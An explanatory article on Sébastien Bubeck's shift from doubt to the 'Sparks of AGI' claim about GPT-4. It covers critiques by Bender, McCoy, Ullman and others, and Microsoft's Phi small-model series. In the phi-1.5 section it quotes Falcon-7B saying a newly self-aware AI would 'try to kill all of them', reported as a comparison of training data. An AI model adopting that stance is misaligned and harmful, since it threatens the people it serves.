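# Sébastien Bubeck's change of mind about large language models and the "Sparks of AGI" paper

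## What did Bubeck doubt before GPT-4, and what changed his mind?

Sébastien Bubeck is a French mathematician who studies machine learning theory. In autumn 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, he and a small group at Microsoft began testing it in secret. He later said he had not expected to live to see a machine he would call intelligent. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a March 2023 paper by fourteen researchers with Bubeck as lead author, argued that GPT-4 showed the beginnings of such intelligence. He has since moved to OpenAI.

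GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A neural network is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, the network receives a line of text without its last word and computes a guess. The training procedure compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the parameters to make later guesses slightly better. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to predict another. In an example from This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 radio programme, a likely word after "Sorry, I'm gonna be home" is "late". (The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Nobody programs in rules of logic or a table of facts, so many researchers expected such a system to produce fluent imitation and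 little else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. There is no agreed test for it, so two competent people can read the same GPT-4 output and disagree about whether it shows AGI.

Before he worked on language models, Bubeck studied the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and plays one of them in each of T rounds. In each round, the gambler must choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying another to learn more about its payout. Bubeck (2017), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, measured the player's performance by the regret, Tμ* − E[Y₁ + … + Y_T], where μ* is the average payout of the best machine and Y_t is the reward in round t. The regret is the amount the player can expect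 to lose by not knowing from the start which machine is best. He also wrote a book on convex optimization, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and worked on adversarial robustness, which concerns networks whose answers change when someone alters the input very slightly. The CV that Bubeck (2017) posted at Microsoft lists a doctorate in Lille, a year in Barcelona, an assistant professorship at Princeton from 2011 to 2014, and then Microsoft Research.

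### What he expected, and what he wrote at the time

In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the month of GPT-4's release, Bubeck recalled the timetable he had in mind as a PhD student. He thought a program might beat people at the board game Go by the end of the 2010s. Multiplayer video games such as StarCraft II would come next, and language would take perhaps twenty years longer than Go, until around 2040. Instead, he said, everything "got compressed into the 2010s", and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had "basically solved language". His timetable had no date for AGI, which he considered an "unachievable dream" before GPT-4.

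Bubeck recalled these doubts just after publishing the opposite view. His statements from before September 2022 are milder. Microsoft Research (2018) introduced him on its podcast as someone who held that AI, despite the buzz, was still a science in its infancy. In February 2022, Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) reported on a proof by Bubeck and Mark Sellke that, to remember well, networks need far more parameters than researchers had thought. The theorem leaves open whether a big network can reason, but Bubeck was hardly opposed to big networks.

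The best evidence of Bubeck's views before GPT-4 is a June 2022 paper he co-wrote with five others, a few months before he saw the model. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, learn to follow a chain of reasoning. They wrote that large transformers "seem to exhibit unexpected emergent behaviors", such as basic reasoning ability, and that there was very little understanding of what these models learn. Neither remark suggests that Bubeck thought the whole approach was hopeless.

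The LEGO task (short for Learning Equality and Group Operations) consists of puzzles such as "d = −c; b = −a; c = +b; a = +1". The clauses are scrambled, so the solver has to start from a = 1 and work along the chain to find that b is −1, c is −1 and d is 1. Zhang and colleagues built chains of twelve variables, trained networks on the values of the first six, and tested them on the rest. When BERT, a standard transformer, started from random parameters, it learned the first six but did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh. A copy of BERT already trained on ordinary text did much better on the longer chains and needed far less training on the puzzles.

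In the 2023 podcast, Bubeck described a larger version of this project. In this version, one network was trained on school equations with three variables, and another on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. The first failed on equations with four or five variables, while the second solved them. He said the diverse data had forced the second network to find "unifying principles" and "canonical" components of intelligence, which it could then combine.

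Some of the differences between the podcast and the paper come from Bubeck simplifying for an audience. He spoke of linear equations where the paper used plus and minus signs, and the paper's better network was trained on ordinary text first and the puzzles afterwards. The change in the explanation matters more. In 2022 the authors traced much of the benefit to two patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer connects one position in a text with another. One pattern links every occurrence of the same symbol, and the other links neighbours within a clause. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols did no harm, so the network was not drawing on what it had learned about those signs. The authors then taught a fresh network to imitate just the two patterns, using random data and no real text, and it too gained a large advantage. They suggested that pretraining may help by providing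 a "simple" better starting point, "rather than complex knowledge". The two accounts can be reconciled, since a habit of linking equal symbols could be called a component of intelligence. But Bubeck was far readier to use that word in 2023 than he and his co-authors had been in the paper nine months earlier, and the main thing that had happened to him in between was his encounter with GPT-4.

The LEGO paper also shows that he knew a right answer can mislead. Some networks worked out the last variable in the chain before most of the others, perhaps by counting minus signs, since an even number gives 1 and an odd number gives −1. This shortcut is correct, but networks that had the chance to learn it did worse on the variables in the middle. Researchers still use the task to study such shortcuts, as in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026).

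### The proof that LLMs could never reason

Bubeck described his doubts much more strongly in June 2025, in a Microsoft Research podcast with Bill Gates and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division. GPT-3, he now said, had been "parroting" the web. The first model to make him question his view was DALL-E, OpenAI's 2021 image generator, which could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado and so seemed to have some understanding of both. He granted that such models understood concepts but thought they could not reason, and he spent a year trying to prove this as a theorem about "autoregressive" transformers, which produce each word from the words before it. He then brought Gates and Lee an example of something he believed no LLM would be able to do. Gates had recently seen a new model from OpenAI and suggested trying the example on it, and the model "solved it on the spot".

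If it happened that way, it was an unusually clear refutation. The date fits, since Gates placed his own demonstration in September 2022, in a passage Aaronson quotes in *On overexcitable children*. But Bubeck did not say what the example was, and the story has little outside support. Lee had said a moment earlier that he no longer remembered Bubeck's first encounter with the model. The LEGO paper contains no impossibility argument, though it would be an odd place for one, since it studies BERT, which reads its whole input at once and is not autoregressive.

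This account is also hard to reconcile with the one Bubeck gave in 2023. GPT-3 could have "solved language" and still have been a parrot, if fluency is not intelligence, but the turning point is harder to explain. In 2023 Bubeck described a period of playing with GPT-4 when every good answer left him wondering whether the model had found it on the internet. He said he became convinced at the end of that period, on the night of the unicorn. Perhaps the meeting ended his belief that reasoning was impossible, and the unicorn persuaded him that he was looking at intelligence. That is a guess, and he has not reconciled the two accounts himself.

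In 2022, even simple mathematics from a language model impressed Bubeck. In *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an OpenAI podcast from April 2026, he recalled that before ChatGPT existed, he "fell from [his] chair" when Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, gave him the line through some points in the plane.

### Testing in secret

Lee chose a few Microsoft researchers to examine GPT-4, and Bubeck was the first. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and a small group began meeting on Fridays to compare notes, since they could talk to nobody else. Their main difficulty was contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. Google's researchers had hidden a code in the files of BIG-bench, their benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), to detect contamination, and Bubeck said that GPT-4 had learned the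 code. So the group made up tasks that they thought nobody had posted online.

One of the first examples was a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In the usual proof, you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one. No prime on the list divides the result, so the list must be missing a prime. GPT-4's poem was good enough to make Bubeck ask "What is going on?", he told a seminar at MIT, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times. It is a weak test of reasoning, because textbooks have repeated this proof for centuries and only its combination with verse was new.

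The next task was to find a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT, the weaker public model, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, laying the laptop across them, and then adding the bottle, with the nail point upwards on its cap. Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer". Neither the radio programme nor the newspaper reports that anyone tested it with real objects. Still, GPT-4's answer was much better, and avoiding an absurd answer like ChatGPT's requires some knowledge of eggs and nails.

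Then Bubeck woke one night wondering whether a model that had learned from words could draw. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. His young daughter loved unicorns. GPT-4's code drew an oval body on four rectangular legs with small square hooves, a mane, and a yellow triangle on the head. Although the drawing was poor, he had trouble getting back to sleep after seeing it.

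His old field helps to explain why this picture changed his mind when the rhyming proof had not. Earlier networks could label photographs of cats and dogs, but tiny changes to the image could change the label, and researchers took this as a sign that the networks had never acquired the concept of a cat. This drawing had little in it except the concept of a unicorn, with a horn, a tail and legs each roughly in the right place.

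His colleague Ece Kamar objected that there must be a similar unicorn somewhere in the training data. As a control test, the researchers took GPT-4's code, deleted the part that drew the horn, and turned the animal to face the other way. They then opened a new session, gave the model the altered code, told it that this was a unicorn without its horn, and asked it to add one. GPT-4 put the new horn on the head.

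That rules out the simplest explanation. A new session keeps nothing from the earlier conversation, and it is hard to believe that anyone had posted this particular reversed and hornless unicorn along with the missing piece. The model had to work out from the code where the horn should go, but how it did so is less clear. A comment marking the head would have revealed the answer. Kamar's remark that they could "strip down all of the code" suggests that the team removed such hints, though she did not say so explicitly. Even without labels, a crude rule learned from other drawings of animals, such as looking for the small oval at the top of one end, would put the horn in the right spot. The test shows that GPT-4 could work with the parts of a drawing it had never seen. Whether that amounts to understanding what a unicorn is, as Bubeck concluded, depends on how demanding a definition of "understanding"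 one uses. Outsiders could not repeat the test on the same model because the public never had access to that early version.

### Eldan, Lee and the word "skeptic"

Two of Bubeck's colleagues are clearer examples of converted skeptics than he is. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who also co-wrote the LEGO paper, explained his doubts to This American Life by comparing LLMs to his wife, a psychologist who can keep up a conversation with mathematicians for a minute or two by repeating phrases she has picked up from him. He thought LLMs were "bullshitting" in the same way, and that better models would merely last longer before someone caught them out. Long mathematical conversations with GPT-4 gradually weakened his doubts. He felt he was "running out of ammo", and he eventually accepted the model as an intellectual being by his own standards. A moment later he qualified this, saying that perhaps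 he would not call it intelligent, only capable of what an intelligent person can do.

More was at stake in Lee's resistance, because Microsoft was investing heavily in OpenAI. At his first demonstration, GPT-4 answered a biology question and justified the answer, repeatedly using the word "because". He thought it was a "correlation machine" that could not possibly follow cause and effect. In the introduction to Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, from March 2025, he recalled being annoyed with colleagues he felt were "being duped". His view changed when he used the model himself. In one test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-4 correctly said where each man would think the cat was, and added that the box and the basket think nothing. The puzzle is well known, so it may have been in the model's training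 data. Lee still lost sleep over GPT-4, but he would not say that it truly understood.

Both men were also looking back, but Lee's versions from 2023 and 2025 agree on the main points, and each man could state the position he gave up. Bubeck's earlier position differs from one account to another. He can be called an "LLM skeptic" in the sense that he was a theorist who thought real machine intelligence lay beyond his lifetime and who, if the 2025 story is accurate, spent a year privately trying to prove a limit on what LLMs could do, but he was not a public critic. He was already studying these networks for a living, and none of his recorded statements from before September 2022 denies that they could come to reason.

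Bubeck greatly changed his opinion of what the models could do, and also his explanation of why they could do it. In 2023 he suggested that intelligence might be the only structure that makes sense of all the data in a training set as large and varied as GPT-4's. He called this "a reasonable hypothesis" and thought it could take decades to find out whether it was correct. He still did not call GPT-4 full AGI, because it kept no memory between sessions and could not easily learn anything new.

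Bubeck did not change his mind about danger in the same way, because he had no developed view of it beforehand. He first felt excitement, then within a few days some worry about the pace ("I do worry where is this going"). Later in the same podcast he proposed letting future systems run their own experiments in simulators, then added that this might mean letting them run code and use the internet, and that it was not hard to imagine what could go wrong. When his host asked what the field should aim for, he declined to give a view and said the community should work it out together.

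## What did the "Sparks" paper and talk claim, and do the criticisms hold?

The 155-page "Sparks" paper argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be considered an early, still incomplete AGI, largely because of the range of tasks it could do. According to Khaleej Times, GPT-4 wrote a program to judge a person's risk of diabetes, a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of LLMs, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's run for US president. Bubeck and his colleagues believed that this kind of behaviour demonstrated a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and skills.

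The boldness of the thesis depends on what "general" means. Bubeck used it to describe a system that can reason about any topic you bring up, use tools and deal with people. He told Microsoft Research that a general intelligence need not cope with every environment or make the best possible decisions, since people do neither. He agreed with his host that this was "lowercase" AGI, and reserved the capital letters for a system that could also remember and learn. The New York Times, however, described AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Much of the later disagreement was between people using these two definitions.

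### New tests in place of benchmarks

Bubeck had reasons for setting benchmarks aside besides the contamination he had found with BIG-bench. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a practice website on mock interviews for a software job at Amazon, but Bubeck thought it would be misleading to announce that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because they can assume a person will. Many other abilities can't be scored against a single right answer. If GPT-4 writes a film review unlike the one in the answer key, its review may be worse or better.

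Bubeck and his co-authors relied on their own tasks, such as the egg-stacking puzzle and the unicorn, and judged the answers themselves. Readers learn that GPT-4 once stacked the eggs sensibly, but not how often it would do so. The linguist Kyle Mahowald objected to this reliance on selected single examples. Ece Kamar, a co-author, told the New York Times that the behaviours were "not always consistent".

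The objection is stronger against some examples than others. A model is very unlikely to write working code for a recognisable unicorn by luck, so even one drawing is decent evidence that it can do the task. One correct answer to a puzzle with two possible answers is weak evidence, because it could easily be a guess. A handful of successes also can't establish "flexible" understanding, which depends on how well a system copes when the details change.

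### Memory, invented facts and planning

The authors acknowledged several weaknesses. Bubeck could teach GPT-4 to use an invented programming tool, but it kept nothing between sessions, so he had to explain the tool again the next day. Only retraining could make the lesson permanent. GPT-4 also made up facts. When the authors asked for the location of the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3. A second copy of GPT-4 could catch inventions in a summary by comparing it with the original text, but Bubeck had no remedy for mistakes about the outside world.

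He considered weak planning especially serious for mathematics. In his favourite demonstration, GPT-4 had to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to get a different total. He did not give a target in the podcast, but 798 works as an example. The original total is 21 + 567 = 588, so the change has to add exactly 210.

| Digit to change | Effect of raising it by 1 | Steps needed to add 210 |
|---|---|---|
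| 3 in 3 × 7 | +7 | 30, but a 3 can rise by only 6 |
| 7 in 3 × 7 | +3 | 70, but a 7 can rise by only 2 |
| 2 in 21 | +270 | less than one |
| 1 in 21 | +27 | about 7.8, not a whole number |
| 2 in 27 | +210 | 1 |
| 7 in 27 | +21 | 10, but a 7 can rise by only 2 |

The answer is to change 27 to 37, which you find by trying digits one at a time until one works. Bubeck said that GPT-4 instead named a digit more or less at random. That digit was then part of the text from which it predicted the following words, so it produced a justification for the choice, with further mistakes if necessary.

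A model that predicts the next word could still do the search in the table if it wrote out the search before answering. Bubeck had noticed that GPT-4 did arithmetic somewhat better when he made it print each step. He suspected that next-word prediction was good enough for training, but that a system would need something "slightly different" when writing, to plan and go back over its errors.

Later models largely supported his view. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, learned by trial and reward to write a long chain of working before its final answer, and other laboratories built similar "reasoning" models. These models still write one token at a time, but they can try an idea, reject it in writing and start again. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) compared several generations of models on 360 newly written planning problems and used a separate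 program to check every solution. GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-5 did about as well as the best classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a sequence of actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, against 234 for the best classical planner. Scores fell when the problems used meaningless names for objects and actions, though Gemini stayed competitive. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a hard block-stacking set, while two classical planners with a five-minute limit solved 22 and 13. The problems were chosen to strain the planners, so the comparison favours GPT-5.2, but it could not have solved all 48 by guessing.

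### The MIT talk

On 22 March 2023 Bubeck presented the paper at MIT, and the 48-minute recording reached people who would not have read the 155-page paper. The design researcher Don Norman, in *GPT-4* (2023), called the paper and the video "required reading and watching" for anyone interested in the subject. One long-standing doubter of AGI wrote on the Gurteen Knowledge Blog (2023) that the video had made them rethink the future of AI, though they still had doubts. A few weeks later Bubeck gave a version of the talk at the University of Washington and asked his hosts not to record it.

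The paper also entered politics the same spring, when the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" cited it in a footnote as support for the statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, traced that footnote in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that was critical of the paper.

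### Secrecy, publicity and overclaiming

Critics could test only the public GPT-4, which OpenAI had since trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said this version was less powerful than the early one. A pass by the public GPT-4 therefore supports the paper, but if it fails a test, the authors can reply that the early version might have passed. Inventing new tasks partly addressed the secrecy about training data, but critics still couldn't test the early version, so this objection stands. Outsiders could, and did, test the general thesis on the public model and its successors.

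Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of turning the research paper into a "PR pitch". He pointed out that the paper's introduction called its approach subjective and informal. Bubeck and Peter Lee said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and chose the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. That comes close to admitting that the title was advertising, if only to other researchers. A commercial interest does not make the findings false, and a pure sales pitch would be unlikely to dwell on GPT-4's inability to plan when doing arithmetic. But the interest does make independent checks more important, so the paper's use of a hidden model is most damaging on this point.

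Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, thought that the paper showed "some interesting phenomena" and then made "some really over-the-top claims", according to the Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), a notice of an article in WIRED. Ringer worried that such talk leads people to trust deeply flawed systems. The charge seems too strong for the paper's thesis, which includes the qualifiers "early" and "incomplete". It fits Bubeck's publicity much better. He announced the paper on Twitter with "time to face it, the sparks of #AGI have been ignited". In the podcast he called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" and said that he could not distinguish its grasp of other people's thoughts from an adult's. His evidence for the last claim was some good advice it had given him after an argument with his wife.

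### Human tests for a different kind of system

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected to the whole comparison. She told the New York Times that people anthropomorphise any complicated machine, and that treating AI and humans as contestants in a game show is the wrong way to think about it. Bubeck would accept much of this. In the podcast he called anthropomorphism "a big danger" and said GPT-4's intelligence was clearly unlike a human's, since it could solve Olympiad-level problems and then fail to add two numbers. But people who can solve hard problems can generally solve easy ones too. If that isn't true of GPT-4, it is less clear what we can infer from any one of its successes.

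Bender made this point more precisely when she said the paper lacked construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown its tests measure intelligence in a language model. Passing a bar exam may be evidence of how a future lawyer will perform, because we know roughly what else a person who passes it can do, but we don't know this about an LLM. Bender had only skimmed the paper, and Bubeck had said much the same about job interviews, but her criticism also applies to his replacement tests. An unpublished egg-stacking puzzle avoids contamination, but that doesn't make it a test of intelligence.

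Bender and Hanna also objected to the source of the paper's definition of intelligence. "Sparks" took it from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994 and that Linda Gottfredson republished in a 1997 editorial. The signatories were responding to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and social class. They also asserted that average IQ differs between racial groups, with Black and Hispanic Americans below whites, and denied that IQ tests were biased against Black Americans. Bender called this "flat out racism". Her objection to the choice of source is hard to answer, because "Sparks" needed only a working definition and presented this one as a neutral reference. It has little force against the paper's findings about GPT-4, which do not depend on any claim about groups of people.

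### What outsiders found

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem of human tests. They asked what kinds of mistakes a system trained to predict words on the internet would make, rather than starting from human abilities. They acknowledged that "Sparks" has a section on the limits of this kind of training, but thought that researchers had neglected these limits when designing tests.

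One of their eleven tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it requires no judgement, so the meaning of the message should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would. A model looks for the output that maximises P(output | input), and by Bayes' rule this is the same as maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

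For a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages will look possible, and the second factor, how likely the sentence is regardless of the input, will bias the model towards ordinary English.

To test this, they took sentences from a news site, swapped in unlikely words, and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the sentences were written in a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely ones correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task. It could multiply 328 by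 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when the numbers were 7/5 and 31 it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. In a cipher with an unusual shift, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A person who had understood the cipher would not make that mistake. McCoy and colleagues were careful to say that some cases are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs cannot do them, and they used plain prompts where step-by-step instructions might have helped. Even so, their results count against the word "flexible". They also give Mahowald's objection more bite, because someone who makes up a test in natural English will tend to choose questions with likely answers, and GPT-4 was at its best on those. (The unicorn escapes this to some extent, since drawing one in TikZ is hardly a common task.)

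The same team repeated part of the study on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. On most tasks it did nearly as well on rare versions as on common ones, and a gap reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. The weakness had shrunk a great deal in eighteen months, but it still followed the pattern the team had predicted from next-word training.

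Bubeck's claim about other minds holds up less well. In February 2023, a month before the "Sparks" paper, Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of standard puzzles in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one puzzle, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she should believe the label, and GPT-3.5 got this right. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam would believe it held chocolate. In another version, Sam could not read, and the probability was 98%. Ullman also changed the story of John, Mark and the cat by asking where Mark thought the cat was, though Mark had moved it to the box himself. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability.

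Ullman did not test GPT-4, which gave the right answer for Mark when Lee tried a similar version. That is real progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't bring GPT-4 up to an adult's level. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reviewed the later studies in *Understanding Large Language Models*. GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests that were probably in its training data, but it scored about ten percentage points below them on a set that researchers wrote from scratch. On forty new stories about false beliefs, it did about as well as six-year-olds. Keller and Eisenmann also offer a more charitable explanation for failures like the transparent bag. A model that has only read about bags may not infer that Sam can see through this one, and when researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors went away. Those errors came more from gaps in knowledge of the physical world than from an inability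 to represent what someone else believes.

### The debate of March 2025

Two years after the paper, Bender debated Bubeck, who was by then at OpenAI, on stage in California about whether LLMs understand or merely mimic their training data. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises the exchange. Bender, who helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" for these models, argued that they learn only the form of words, while human understanding also draws on context and cues from the speaker. In her view, a chatbot seems to make sense because the reader supplies the meaning. She called understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and said that the data needed to check it must not be hidden.

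Her demand for open data is reasonable, and the "Sparks" paper could not meet it. But she also held that a model's output is only a test of how closely the model fits its training data, however much the text resembles reasoning. If so, it is hard to see what an LLM could write that would count in its favour, and experiments like McCoy's or Ullman's cannot settle the dispute.

Bubeck had become vaguer about whether LLMs understand. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn". Now he said that understanding was "in the eye of the beholder", that benchmarks could not reveal it, and that people might do better to ask whether a chatbot had helped them to understand something. It is much easier to defend the claim that a chatbot helps people understand things, because a textbook does that too. He agreed that anthropomorphising chatbots was "not great", in the museum's paraphrase,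 and said he disliked the term "AI" because LLMs are not intelligent in the way humans are. In closing, Bender urged the audience to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts. Bubeck told them to try the tools and decide for themselves, and described LLMs as both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting.

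## What did the Phi models show about size and data?

Bubeck also had a plan for finding out where GPT-4's abilities came from. In the March 2023 podcast, he told Microsoft Research that the field needed a "physics of AI". He mainly wanted to explain emergence, the sudden appearance of new abilities as researchers enlarge a network and its training data. In the series of Google models he gave as an example, the one with 8 billion parameters could do a little arithmetic, the one with 60 billion could also translate, and the one with 500 billion could explain jokes.

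Bubeck compared studying GPT-4 to staring at a waterfall to try to understand the phases of water. A physicist would run controlled experiments on pure water in a laboratory, as Bubeck's group had done with the LEGO puzzles. A physicist would also build a simplified mathematical model and compare its predictions with reality. The group had tried this with the threshold unit, which outputs zero whenever its input is too small, and which Bubeck considered the most basic element of reasoning. In their model, the emergence of this unit was related to instability in training, which engineers normally try to eliminate.

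### Stories for three-year-olds

Small models suit this kind of work because a researcher can train many of them, control everything in their data and look inside them afterwards. But Eldan and Li (2023) noted in *TinyStories* that models of the time with around 125 million parameters rarely produced more than a few consistent words. They wondered whether English was too hard for a network of that size, or whether the huge number of facts on the web was overwhelming it.

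To find out, they made a dataset that kept the grammar and reasoning of ordinary English but very few of the facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Text that one model writes to train another is called synthetic data. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to write similar stories, so Eldan and Li drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random each time from a list of about 1,500 words. One story had to include "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient".

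Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from these stories to write several paragraphs of consistent and almost grammatical English. In one test, models continued a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote that the soup was "too old" and had Jane shout that she liked her soup "old and fresh". A TinyStories model with 28 million parameters wrote that the soup was bitter, and that Tom apologised and found her some bread and cheese.

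The comparison favours the small model, which had trained only on children's stories and was tested on one. GPT-4 also graded the results, although it had helped write the training data. But Eldan and Li showed that a very small network can learn to write coherent English if it doesn't have to learn much else. Anyone can check this, because the stories are public and training a model on them usually takes less than a day on one graphics processor.

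### Textbooks and exercises

In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang, Bubeck, Eldan, Li and fourteen colleagues then tried the same idea on a more useful task, writing short Python programs. Researchers had been relying on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves fairly predictably with more computing power and larger networks. This group tried improving the data instead. Their model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters.

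They started with over 35 million samples of public Python code. Much of it was poor teaching material, such as fragments that made no sense without other files. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner. The team trained a simple classifier to predict these ratings, ran it over the whole collection, and kept about 6 billion of the 35 billion tokens.

GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks from prompts that varied the topic and the intended reader. It also wrote about 880,000 exercises, each with a description of a function and its code. The team trained phi-1 on the filtered code and the textbooks for about eight passes, which took less than four days on eight graphics processors. Training on the exercises took another seven hours.

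The main test was HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems that each describe a short Python function. A model's code counts as correct only if it passes every test for that function. With one attempt at each problem, phi-1 solved 50.6%. StarCoder, which had 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, scored 34%, or 41% with a specially written prompt. GPT-3.5, which had written phi-1's textbooks, scored 47%. Only GPT-4 (67%) and the 16-billion-parameter WizardCoder (57%) did better than phi-1 in the paper's comparison.

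The title "Textbooks Are All You Need" overstates how much the textbooks contributed. The team also trained a smaller version with 350 million parameters, which scored 12% on HumanEval with unfiltered code, 18% with filtered code, 20% when the textbooks were added, and 45% after training on the exercises. The exercises were less than 3% of the data and had the same format as HumanEval, which raised the concern that GPT-3.5 had included test problems in them.

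### Was phi-1 trained on the test?

The team first looked for strings of thirteen words that appeared in both the exercises and HumanEval. They found four, all coincidences. This check is weak when a model has written the data, because the model can easily reword a test question. LMSYS (2023), a research group that evaluates chatbots, found rephrased test questions in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by GPT.

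Gunasekar and colleagues therefore also compared the meaning and structure of the code. They found that 71 of the HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. They removed the matching exercises, about 42,500 in all, and trained the model again. Converted from percentages into numbers of problems solved, the results were:

| Model | 71 problems with a close match | 93 other problems | All 164 |
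|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 58 | 25 | 83 |
| phi-1, retrained without the matches | 53 | 30 | 83 |
| StarCoder, with special prompt | 41 | 27 | 68 |

The retrained model did just as well overall, so near-copies of the test can't explain phi-1's score. But phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from problems that resembled its exercises, and it solved two fewer of the others than StarCoder did. When the team loosened its definition of similarity and removed 40% of the exercises, the retrained model solved 74 problems, against StarCoder's 68. The team called this "a large margin", but a difference of six problems could easily be luck.

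A separate group with no access to the exercises also wrote 50 deliberately odd problems, and GPT-4 marked the answers. Gunasekar and colleagues described phi-1's score of 52% as "significantly higher" than StarCoder's 51%.

Phi-1 seems to have been about as good as StarCoder at unfamiliar problems and much better at the kind it had been trained on. That is still remarkable for a model one twelfth the size, trained on about a twentieth as much text, even though it could only write Python.

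### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) kept phi-1's size and design for the next model, phi-1.5, but added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily life and other people's thoughts to the training data. They also ran the best-controlled experiment in the series by training an identical network on only filtered web text and code. That network got less than 3% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, which is about what it would get by guessing. phi-1.5 got 40% by writing short programs to work out the answers. The difference must come from the training data, though the experiment can't show whether the synthetic text helped because it was clear or because a much stronger model had written it.

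Training on textbooks also changed what the model wrote about AI. Li and colleagues asked several models to continue a sentence about the first thing a newly self-aware AI would do. Falcon-7B, trained on web data, wrote that it would "try to kill all of them". phi-1.5 wrote that it would try to understand the motives behind its instructions. phi-1.5 still gave bad answers to 34 of 86 provocative prompts, compared with 50 for Falcon-7B and 54 for Llama 2-7B.

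phi-2 had 2.7 billion parameters, built on what phi-1.5 had learned, and brought back some carefully chosen web text. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* (2023) announced that it matched models up to 25 times larger on complex benchmarks, while admitting that the Phi models were "still far from the frontier models".

phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, could run on an iPhone without an internet connection. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), it scored 69% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, close to GPT-3.5's 71%. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA it managed only 64%, against 86%. This was partly deliberate, since the team had removed facts such as the result of a particular football match to leave more room for reasoning. They also found that some scores improved much less between their 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions than between the two smaller ones, and suspected that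 the data mixture didn't yet suit the largest model.

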